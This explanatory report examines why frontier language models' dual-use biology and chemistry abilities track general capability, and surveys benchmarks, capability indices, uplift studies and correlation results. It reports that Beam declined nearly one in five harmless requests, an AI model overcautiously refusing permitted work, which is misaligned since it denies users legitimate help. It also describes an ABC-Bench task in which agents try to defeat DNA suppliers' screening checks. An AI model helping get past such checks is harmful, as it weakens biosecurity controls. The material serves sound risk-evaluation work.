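# Why dual-use biology and chemistry capabilities rise with general capability in frontier language models

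## What are dual-use biology and chemistry capabilities, and how are they measured?

A dual-use capability is an ability that serves legitimate science or commerce but could also serve someone who intends harm. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have many such abilities, including summarising the literature on a virus, suggesting why an experiment failed and writing code to analyse chemical data. A vaccine developer and a person planning an attack might both want that help. The most capable models at any given time, known as frontier models, tend to be better at this work than earlier models, and they also tend to be better at mathematics, law and programming. The United Kingdom launched an institute to test leading models in November 2023, and chemical and biological capabilities were among its main concerns, according to *Dual-use capabilities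 of concern of biological AI models* by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues.

### Where the idea of dual use comes from

Biologists have argued about dual use for decades. US policy uses the term "dual-use research of concern" for life-science research that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety. It is hard to decide which research fits that description. One approach is to list dangerous organisms. Lists are easy to follow and still work well for deciding who may hold a live sample. But biologists can now use parts of some organisms to give new traits to others, so an unlisted organism can become dangerous. A US policy of May 2024 gave its highest priority to experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, whichever pathogen the work started from. Pannu and colleagues want AI evaluators to take a similar approach and test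 what a model enables people to do, without tying the test to a list of pathogens.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, takes a similar approach to chemistry. It counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Some ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used as weapons, so a rule based on substances alone would have banned too much or too little.

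It is hard to check the purpose of a question put to a language model. The model usually receives no proof of who typed the question or why, and it can give the same answer to a student and an attacker. A model can also acquire dual-use capabilities that its developer didn't set out to build. Pannu and colleagues write mainly about models that learn from biological data such as gene and protein sequences, whose developers intended them for biology. A general language model learns mostly from text, including a good deal of scientific text.

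### Shared skills and rising scores

"Dual-use capability rises with general capability" can mean two different things. (General capability is how well a model does across many unrelated tasks, which people usually sum up in one score.)

The claim that dual-use capabilities rise with general capability can mean that useful and harmful work in biology and chemistry draw on the same skills, so a model that can do what a working chemist needs can also do much of what a misuser needs. It can also mean that scores on tests of hazardous knowledge rise with scores on other tests, both across models and from one generation to the next.

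Scores on general and hazardous tasks could rise together even if the tasks don't require the same skills. Shoe size and vocabulary rise together in children, though neither causes the other. Similarly, developers might be training each new model on more text of every kind, including hazardous text. Both sets of scores would then rise even if hazardous knowledge were a separate store of facts that a developer could leave out. Conversely, two tasks might require the same skills, yet scores on them could diverge because one developer removed virology papers from the training data and another did not.

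If the two kinds of work are linked only in their scores, choosing training data carefully might break the link with little loss of useful science. If they need the same skills, breaking the link means giving up some of that science. Scores alone, however many there are, can only show whether the scores are linked. Testing whether the two kinds of work share skills requires examining the tasks themselves and running experiments that try to remove one ability from a model while keeping the other.

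### What a model can do and what a user can get

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit what users can obtain from a model. They are distinct from the model's capabilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes the primary safeguard as refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. A model that declines a request may still be able to answer it.

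Capability and safeguards are also measured separately. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Beam, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Averaged over categories of harm and turns of conversation, Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Neither figure measures how much biology Beam knows, but the second shows that the safeguards also affect legitimate use, since Beam did not fully comply with nearly one in five harmless requests. The distinction between capability and safeguards matters more for open-weight models because the developer cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies or take them back.

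Safeguards can also make capabilities harder to measure. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses the risks of a coding model and compares it with three others. One of those, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refused 3–4% of the questions on Meta's private biology tests. If an evaluator marks refusals as wrong answers, the score understates the model's knowledge. Meta also assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models, so it did not test what the model could do after being retrained for harmful ends, and its scores are best read as a lower bound.

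Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. A model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook, however well it scores on an exam. Measuring uplift requires human participants. In the randomised trials that Pannu and colleagues describe, some participants can use the model and others do the same task without it. These trials take much more work than running a quiz, which is one reason why comparisons across dozens of models rely on benchmarks.

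### Five benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The broadest of the five that matter most here is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Its 15,908 multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Students gathered them from practice exams and other free sources. Crowd workers with no special training answered 34.5% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at roughly 90%. MMLU tests exam knowledge and short problems, but not long or practical tasks. Its subjects include virology and college chemistry, so it partly overlaps with the hazardous-knowledge tests that people compare with it.

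GPQA covers fewer subjects in more depth. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. The Diamond subset, now a standard test of frontier models, contains 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. With so few questions across three sciences, it is hard to distinguish a model's ability in biology from its ability in chemistry. GPQA also doesn't test practical work, and its questions were not chosen for their relevance to misuse.

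LAB-Bench tests something closer to a working biologist's tasks. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, made it, and Meta uses three of its parts: LitQA on the scientific literature, SeqQA on DNA and protein sequences, and ProtocolQA on laboratory procedures. A ProtocolQA question takes a commonly published procedure, introduces a serious error, describes the poor result and asks for the fix. The original questions are multiple-choice, so the options provide hints that a scientist wouldn't have in a laboratory. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that the model had to answer without options. It then gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience, whose median score was 42%. LAB-Bench covers ordinary biology, with little or no chemistry and no questions selected for hazard.

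WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a hazardous-knowledge benchmark. Its questions are a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge and leave out the most dangerous details. Li and colleagues first worked out how a model might help an attacker. Specialists then wrote multiple-choice questions on material that is a precursor to the hazardous knowledge, closely related to it or a component of it. Two other experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The first version had 4,157 questions. The version used later has 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, breaks down as 1,273 in biology, 408 in chemistry and 1,987 in cybersecurity.

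There is some evidence that WMDP's public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy was about the same as on the public biology questions, both before and after they tried to remove the knowledge from the models, though two models is a small sample. WMDP does not measure the ability to combine facts, so Li and colleagues consider low scores more informative than high ones: a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to combine that knowledge into a sequence of steps.

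The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators, is meant to fill part of that gap with troubleshooting problems from virology laboratories. Meta classes it as a private test of dual-use capability that covers "formal and tacit" knowledge. Tacit knowledge is what people learn at the bench and seldom write down. OpenAI has used 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, which combine text and images, and reports an average human score of 40%. Keeping such questions private makes it less likely that a model was trained on them, but it also means outsiders cannot easily inspect them. The VCT covers only one branch of biology, and it tests advice about experiments, not the ability to carry them out.

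Of the tests that Meta lists for chemical and biological risk, only WMDP has a chemistry part, and that part has about a third as many questions as the biology part. Claims about dual-use chemistry therefore have less evidence behind them than claims about biology.

### Comparing many models on many tests

Suppose that a researcher has scores for a few dozen models on a general test and on a hazardous-knowledge test, and wants to know whether they go together. The simplest tool is a rank correlation, which says how far two measures put the same models in the same order. Spearman's version, written ρ (rho), runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Without ties,

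ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five models that finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on the general test and B, A, C, D, E on the biology test. Two models have moved by one place, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Rho depends on which models are compared. If they range from weak, old models to the latest ones, rho will be near 1 for almost any two tests of knowledge. It is usually lower among models of similar ability, because small chance differences in their scores can change their ranking.

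When researchers have more than two benchmarks, they often want a single general score, and principal component analysis is a standard way to get one. The researcher rescales every benchmark to have an average of zero and equal spread, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. That sum is the first principal component, and the useful figure is the share of the total variation it captures. In the simple case where every pair among k benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For ten benchmarks, the share is 73% if every pair correlates at 0.7 and 10% if none correlate.

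A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models. The idea comes from human intelligence testing, where people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how people measure AI progress, reports that scores on AI benchmarks are also positively correlated. A general factor summarizes scores without identifying what causes them to move together, so it is relevant to the claim about scores but does not settle the claim about skills.

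Principal component analysis in its basic form needs a full table, with every model tested on every benchmark. Real tables are full of holes. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, copes with that by estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. In the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability θ (theta) and difficulty b:

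P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A model two units above the question has an 88% chance, and a model one unit below it has a 27% chance. Those two percentages are enough to work out that the models are three units apart. Because the same scale measures question difficulty and model ability, researchers can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the two tests.

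### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses item response theory (IRT) to give each model an overall score. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores.

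The ECI treats each benchmark as if it were one long question, and it adds a slope α (alpha) to the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope is how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the expected score rises from 25% for a model at ECI 140 to 72% for one at ECI 150. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08, it rises only from 39% to 59% over the same range. A computer searches for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces the observed scores, without using information about release dates or computing power.

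The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because the predicted scores stay the same if we add ten to every C and D, or if we double every C and D and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, this does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

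Sources disagree on whether equal gaps in ECI scores mean equal gains in capability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of the gaps comes from the assumed shape of the curve, and that other shapes could fit the data just as well but space the models differently. The order of the models is much more reliable, and their ranks alone correlate with the ECI values at about 0.97. This supports using rank correlation, which uses only the order, to compare ECI with hazardous-knowledge scores.

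A single score also doesn't show where a model is specialised. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on a test that involves images. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, so a model trained heavily on biology could have a low ECI and still do well on WMDP or the VCT. The ECI also partly measures biology and chemistry knowledge, because its benchmarks include MMLU and GPQA Diamond. This overlap alone will make its correlation with a biology test a little higher.

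## Which skills do useful research and misuse have in common?

The overlap argument holds that useful and harmful work need many of the same skills. It has three premises:

1. Useful research in biology and chemistry requires certain skills: combining findings from the literature, reasoning about mechanisms, predicting how molecules behave, planning and troubleshooting experiments, and writing code.
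2. Someone who wants to misuse biology or chemistry needs many of the same skills.
3. A model that acquires those skills for research can also apply them to misuse.

If all three premises are true, a developer who makes a model more useful to scientists also makes it more capable of helping with misuse. How much more depends on what "many" means in the second premise. A better research model brings most of the risk with it if misuse needs little beyond the shared skills, but adds much less if misuse also needs several things that no research model provides.

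Developers accept some version of this argument. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that the "same underlying capabilities driving progress" could help people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats, or help highly skilled people to create weapons. Its examples were reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* makes the same point about capabilities that help scientists understand disease and develop treatments. Google DeepMind has said much the same about its Gemini models when scientists combine them with specialised biology tools and databases, according to The AZB's *Google DeepMind Launches AI Bioresilience Program*. In line with the same view, the British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to speed up medical research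 and also try to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

These statements show what developers and governments believe, but they don't say how large the overlap is. That requires going through the skills.

### Finding and combining what is already known

A scientist starting a project has to find out what other people have tried. The relevant results may be spread over dozens of papers that use different terms and sometimes contradict each other. A language model can collect the results, explain the terms and point out the contradictions. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, sees "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a combined answer by typing a question and searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing.

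A person planning an attack would benefit from the same help, and someone untrained might benefit most, since an expert already knows which terms to search for and which papers to distrust. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company worried less about entirely new threats than about people replicating things experts already know well, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). On that view, a model can be dangerous just by passing existing knowledge to someone who lacks it, which is also what a biology student wants from a tutor.

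But research takes more than recall. *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 expert-level problems in the life sciences, responds to the complaint that most existing tests measure either fact retrieval or computational analysis. Questions with one clear answer are a poor measure of the judgement that research projects require, such as deciding what to do when the evidence is incomplete. Li and colleagues similarly warned against reading too much into high WMDP scores.

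### Reasoning about mechanisms and predicting properties

A mechanism is the chain of causes behind an effect, such as how a drug slows the heart or how a virus gets past the immune system. Researchers care about mechanisms because facts alone aren't enough to predict what will happen in a case nobody has tried. Understanding how a virus avoids an immune response can help someone design a better vaccine or try to make a vaccine fail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the same point about biological information in general.

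A well-known example from chemistry predates the current generation of language models. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a model that proposed new drug molecules and avoided those it predicted to be toxic, because a toxic drug is usually no use to a patient. When Urbina and colleagues set the model to seek toxicity instead, it proposed molecules that it predicted to be toxic. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) quotes their conclusion that this took little effort, time or computing power. Von Csefalvay nevertheless considers the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, and remarks that the world already has enough chemical weapons.

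The result directly supports the second premise for this one skill, because the same model did both jobs and only the goal changed. A drug-discovery model has to predict toxicity well to avoid it, so its developer can't remove that ability and still expect safe drug candidates.

The result is much weaker evidence about the danger. The output was a list of predicted molecules, and some predictions might be wrong, while some molecules may be very hard to make. Von Csefalvay's remark also applies, because an attacker who could use a known substance gains little from a list of new ones. The case shows that a useful goal and a harmful goal can share a skill. But because the model was specialized, the case doesn't show that this skill improves as a model gets better at everything else.

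### Planning experiments and working out why they fail

Troubleshooting an experiment takes the same skill whether the goal is useful research or misuse. Experiments in biology often fail, and the cause could be a spoiled ingredient, a faulty instrument or a wrong idea about how the system works. A good troubleshooter lists the likely causes, works out how each would affect the results, and picks a simple test to tell them apart.

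In a June 2025 post, OpenAI said that its models should refuse explicitly harmful requests. Requests about virology experiments, immunology or genetic engineering are harder to handle, because most people who make them are presumably students and scientists. OpenAI trains its models to answer these requests with general explanations, but to withhold step-by-step instructions and detailed laboratory troubleshooting. A student whose experiment has failed needs that detail, so withholding it from attackers also makes the models less useful for legitimate research.

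OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) suggests how useful the skill is to research. (A wet lab is one where people handle physical materials rather than work only on computers.) OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, gave GPT-5 a routine procedure for joining pieces of DNA and copying the result in harmless bacteria, and asked it to make the procedure more efficient. In each round GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations on the joining step. Scientists carried them out, counted the successes and put the best results into the next prompt. They otherwise kept the wording of the prompts fixed, so that any new ideas had to come from the model.

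After five rounds and 44 variations, the scientists had a better way to join the DNA. A separate batch of 13 suggestions gave them a better way to get it into the bacteria. With both changes, the same amount of starting DNA yielded 79 times as many verified copies.

The model was less inventive than that number suggests. The idea OpenAI considers most original was to combine two proteins that it had not seen anyone use together in a laboratory method. This improved the yield 2.6-fold, while a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacterial cells improved it 36-fold. The scientists first tested each variation with a single measurement, and many of the eight best variations did less well when they were repeated. OpenAI also says the gains are specific to its set-up and doesn't expect the new joining method to replace the standard one for most purposes.

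GPT-5 used the results of real experiments to improve a procedure, which it could not have done by repeating a textbook. OpenAI chose a harmless system and a narrow task because it thought better biological reasoning would also affect biosecurity.

### Writing code and controlling laboratory robots

Biologists write programs to compare DNA sequences, analyse measurements and run equipment. Programming is the least biological of the five skills, and it shows most clearly how a general improvement in a model can make it better at biology. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), led by SecureBio, tested this skill in AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, use other tools and act on the results.

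The benchmark has three tasks. In one, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier can manufacture and a laboratory can join into a chosen longer sequence. In another, it writes a program that makes a liquid-handling robot do the joining. In the third, it tries to get past the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders to catch dangerous sequences. The joining technique is standard, and OpenAI tried to improve a commercial version of it in its wet-lab study. The same procedure therefore appears in both a study of AI's benefits and a benchmark of its risks.

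Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. For comparison, they recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and at least two years of Python programming. These experts had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Task | Average expert score | Lowest and highest model scores | Models with a score |
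|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 | 0.70 and 1.00 | 8 |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 | 0.51 and 1.00 | 8 |
| Defeating suppliers' checks | 0.22 | 0.39 and 0.78 | 4 |

The last task has only four scores because the other models refused all or nearly all of the attempts. Three of the models also refused more than half of the attempts at designing DNA pieces. Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the averages, so those three models' scores on that task come only from the remaining attempts.

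Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task on a real machine with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a leading model when they ran the experiment in June 2025. A human assistant gave the model the manufacturer's instructions, photographs of the robot and a description of where everything was. The model wrote the program, and when it wouldn't run, the assistant pasted in the error message and asked for a correction. Once the program ran, nobody changed it. All three attempts produced the right DNA.

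The most common mistakes in those programs were software errors, such as a wrong name for a piece of equipment or a wrong command for the robot's gripper. The model consistently fixed them after seeing the error message once. Programmers fix faulty websites and broken spreadsheet scripts the same way, and models get a great deal of practice at this. The rest of the task is mostly translation, since manuals describe both the laboratory method and the robot's commands. A model that can turn written instructions into working code therefore needs relatively little extra biology to do well, so an improvement in coding can raise a biology score even if the developer has added no biology to the training data.

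The same point weakens the comparison with people. Biologists normally design DNA pieces by hand or with a dedicated design program, but the experts in this study had to write code, and some made coding mistakes. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the models outpaced the experts most consistently at coding. The results are good evidence that agents can do the code-heavy parts of a biologist's work, but they do little to show that agents understand biology better than people with PhDs.

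Models struggled most with suppliers' checks, for which they could find no published method. Both papers on the benchmark interpret this as a weakness in using biology creatively. Coding skill also carries over unevenly. Claude Sonnet 4 had the second-highest score for designing DNA pieces and the lowest for programming the robot, although the exact order is quite uncertain with ten runs per task.

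### Operating specialised design tools

Biological design tools are AI models that learn from biological data instead of text. They can predict a protein's shape, suggest new proteins or estimate what a mutation will do. According to Transformer, working out the shape of a single protein before 2020 took months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A design tool can now predict many shapes quickly, but a user still has to choose the right tool, prepare the input and judge whether the output makes sense.

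A language model can do much of the work involved in using specialised biological design tools. Suppose a researcher wants a more stable version of an enzyme. The language model looks up the enzyme's known structure, selects a tool that proposes variants, writes the input file, runs the tool, passes the results to another program that predicts their shapes, and explains which candidates look promising. The design tool provides most of the specialised biology, while the language model contributes the general skills of reading, planning and coding.

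*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* measures how well language models manage such a sequence on protein-design tasks relevant to misuse. Of six frontier models, three refused every task and three attempted them with varying success. The researchers concluded that language models can lower the barriers to protein design by handling tasks such as finding information. Capability results from three models are too few to show how far this ability follows general capability. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes a related problem: an agent and a design tool may do things together that neither can do as well alone, so testing them separately could miss the risk.

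Design tools also show that dual-use capability doesn't always need general capability. According to Hindustan Times, a relatively small model trained on detailed genetic or structural data can design new biological sequences, and scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used such models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Useful research and misuse still overlap with these tools, because a model that designs proteins well can serve more than one purpose, but general capability mainly affects how many people can operate them.

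### Does a skill learned for one purpose serve another?

The third premise would fail if models learned research skills that worked only on harmless subjects. For example, a model might be able to troubleshoot experiments with baker's yeast but not apply the same reasoning to anything dangerous. The ABC-Bench results make this unlikely for coding, because general-purpose models handled robots and biological software that few programmers ever use.

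Anthropic has more direct evidence from its research on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic found that a distilled model could help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology even when the training answers contained little about biology. Its explanation is that those answers pass on general reasoning ability, which the model then applies to every subject. If so, developers can raise a model's dual-use capability without showing it any new biology, and sorting harmful from harmless training examples would not prevent this.

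Anthropic published no scores with this finding, and it has a commercial interest in discouraging rivals from copying its models. The weaker models had probably also learned some biology in earlier training, and better reasoning may have helped them use it. If so, a developer might be able to weaken the link between general and dual-use capability by removing narrow hazardous knowledge. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that dual-use capability is just a store of dangerous facts, because the stronger model's answers supplied few of those facts.

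### Why a request seldom reveals its purpose

If research and misuse need the same skills, they will often produce the same requests. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes searching 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and finding about 35 separate research efforts. Most were "ordinary civilian science", and some had notable dual-use potential. In the dual-use cases Anthropic examined, the help its Claude models gave ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself.

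Anthropic also published five case studies of work that it judged could support biological weapons development. It banned the users' accounts but does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Several of the projects had a plausible medical or defensive aim. Anthropic's suspicion rested partly on facts outside the conversation, such as which institution would do the work and whether the user had hidden their location.

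A scientist may not know what the work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them the overall goal. If they could have asked a language model for help, their questions would have been honest and looked innocent. An openly stated wish to harm people often suggests that a user is not very sophisticated, so a filter that looks for stated intent will tend to catch the least capable attackers.

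Anthropic's search supports the claim that a company with full access to the conversations, and some information about the users, still could not reliably tell what the research was for. The figure of 35 doesn't measure how common misuse is, because Anthropic picked the institutions on the basis of existing distrust and it alone judged the results, which outsiders can't check.

### What misuse needs beyond the shared skills

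Nobody can carry out an attack with text alone. An attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, and avoid being caught. Legitimate researchers need materials and equipment too, but they get them openly, and a university provides supplier accounts, trained colleagues and a safety office. An attacker has to do without much of that help or explain why they need it, so the same purchase or experiment can be much harder for them. OpenAI accepts that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

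Hands-on skill is another barrier. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an online essay by a chemist who works on AI evaluation, gives everyday examples of this tacit knowledge, such as adapting when a piece of glassware is cracked or noticing that a familiar mixture "doesn't look right". The chemist doubts that anyone could write all of this down, or that it would be worth the effort. If so, a model trained on text would have little of it to learn from, though models that can interpret images and instrument readings may pick up part of it.

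Robots could reduce the need for hands-on lab skill, but so far they are an imperfect substitute. In OpenAI's wet-lab study, a robot carried out both the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's improved versions. The improved version did 2.13 times as well as the standard one on the robot and 2.39 times as well when people did the work, so the ranking was the same in both cases. The robot's absolute yields, however, were about a tenth of what people achieved. Yields that low may be enough for comparing two procedures but far too low for a task where the quantity matters.

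SecureBio cautions that the three tasks in ABC-Bench cover a small part of what an attacker would have to do and leave out many technical and logistical barriers. It does not conclude that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for developing a biological weapon. Trials with human participants are needed to test whether the shared skills give a real person practical help.

Some knowledge is useful almost only for harm. Most biologists never need to know how to defeat a supplier's checks on DNA orders, though the small group of people who build those checks do need to test them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers restrict this ability in all models. For their other two tasks, designing DNA pieces and programming laboratory robots, they recommend tiered access, with some users allowed more than others. The proposal makes sense only if the overlap between research and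 misuse is partial. If every ability were equally useful to scientists and attackers, developers would have no narrow set of abilities they could restrict with little harm to research.

### Should chemistry and biology be assessed separately?

Developers usually treat biological and chemical weapons as one category of risk, and the skills described above serve both sciences. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, written by a chemist, argues for assessing them separately. It accepts that the two fields share many techniques and that some substances, such as toxins and medicines, belong to both, but it objects to the assumption that a test written mainly by biologists also covers chemistry.

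One difference between biology and chemistry is that living things can reproduce. A pathogen can spread from a small release, whereas the harm a chemical can do depends on how much of it someone makes and releases. Skill at increasing production therefore matters more in chemistry. Making a few milligrams of a compound in a laboratory takes different skills from making it on an industrial scale, and a model could be good at advising on one and poor at advising on the other. People who design biology-based tests have little reason to measure that difference.

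Chemistry is also hard to organise around a list of dangerous substances. The risk of a substance depends on the starting materials, the reaction, the scale, the form of the product and its intended use, and changing any one of these can change the risk completely. The chemist doubts that questions about 500 dangerous chemicals would reveal much, because someone can know that a compound is toxic without being able to plan its production or work out why a reaction failed. The essay proposes testing capabilities like planning and troubleshooting, perhaps alongside questions about particular chemicals.

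A reader of the essay objected that chemistry deserves less attention because a chemical attack can't grow into a pandemic. The chemist replied that the argument doesn't depend on the worst cases being equally bad. That reply is reasonable for testing, because an evaluator can consider biology the greater danger and still want to know what a model can do in chemistry, which a virology test can't measure. The objection is stronger when a developer has to decide which tests to fund first.

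Most of the evidence for the overlap argument comes from biology: ABC-Bench, the protein-design tests, OpenAI's wet-lab study and Anthropic's case studies. The main example in chemistry is the work of Urbina and colleagues, which involved a specialised model and a single skill. The argument from planning, troubleshooting and coding probably applies to chemistry too, but testing that would require a chemical counterpart of ABC-Bench, with harmless compounds, realistic laboratory problems and working chemists to compare the models with.

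## Do models that are better in general also know more hazardous biology and chemistry?

Among models that differ a lot in ability, those with higher general scores nearly always do better on tests of hazardous biology and chemistry. The pattern is much harder to see among models of similar ability, where small samples and noisy scores could hide it.

### A general score for 26 models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety capture anything apart from general capability. If they don't, a developer can train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores as progress on safety. One of the benchmarks was WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, so the paper also gave the first systematic measurement of how this knowledge relates to general capability.

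Ren and colleagues began with 26 open-weight chat models, which are trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions. The models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. The researchers tested each one on twelve general benchmarks covering common sense, logic, school and competition mathematics, medical exams, reading and the broad exam questions of MMLU. They then combined the results using principal component analysis. The first component captured 70.8% of the variation between models, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

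Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the WMDP scores, which was −87.5% for biology and −81.1% for chemistry. The correlations are negative because they defined every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. They therefore reversed the WMDP scores, so a model that answered 70% of the questions correctly got a lower score than one that answered 40%. Reversing the scores changes only the sign of the correlation. The correlation between capability and hazardous knowledge was therefore +87.5% for biology and +81.1% for chemistry, which means that more capable models tended to know more of the hazardous material.

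The table gives these results with the signs turned round, along with two others from the same paper.

| WMDP questions | Capability score, 26 chat models | Capability score, 27 base models | Training compute, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.908 | 0.830 |

The correlations were higher for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chat models. Perhaps this is because developers do that later training differently, which shifts the scores in different ways.

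The last column replaces the capability score with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Ren and colleagues had figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. Where no published figure existed, they estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The capability score includes MMLU and a medical exam, which both contain some biology, so it was bound to correlate with a biology test to some extent. Compute is a useful check because it doesn't come from a test and so has no such overlap. It still correlated with WMDP slightly more strongly than the capability score did.

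### How high is a correlation of 0.81?

The WMDP correlations are not directly comparable with the 67.5% average correlation that Ren and colleagues report among their twelve general benchmarks. The 67.5% is for pairs of individual benchmarks, while the WMDP figures compare one benchmark with a combination of twelve. Every benchmark has quirks, such as an odd question format or a batch of badly worded items, and these partly cancel out in a combination. A test will therefore usually correlate better with the combination than with any single member of it, so WMDP's higher figures don't by themselves show that it is unusually closely tied to general capability.

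A simple calculation shows how much better. Suppose that a new test has the same correlation r with each of k benchmarks, and that those benchmarks also correlate at r with one another. Its correlation with their equally weighted sum is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.675 and k = 12, the expected correlation between the capability score and an ordinary benchmark outside the twelve is about 0.81. The correlation for WMDP chemistry is almost exactly that, and the one for biology is a little higher.

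In the same paper, the twelve benchmarks used to produce the capability score correlate with it at 83% on average. MMLU correlates at 83.2%, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science that was not among the twelve, correlates at 77.7%. By comparison, WMDP behaves like another general benchmark, even though its questions were chosen for their relevance to weapons. A model's WMDP score therefore added little information beyond its other scores.

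The difference between the biology and chemistry correlations is too small to interpret. If the 26 models were independent, a standard approximation would put the true correlation at 0.74 to 0.94 for biology and 0.62 to 0.91 for chemistry. The real uncertainty is larger because eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5 and presumably learned from similar data.

Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis because they were technically difficult to score. GPT-4o scored well above every open model on a shortened version of the capability score. The study's correlations therefore describe models some way behind the best of 2024, and every model in it is now old.

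### Twelve commercial models from 2023 to 2026

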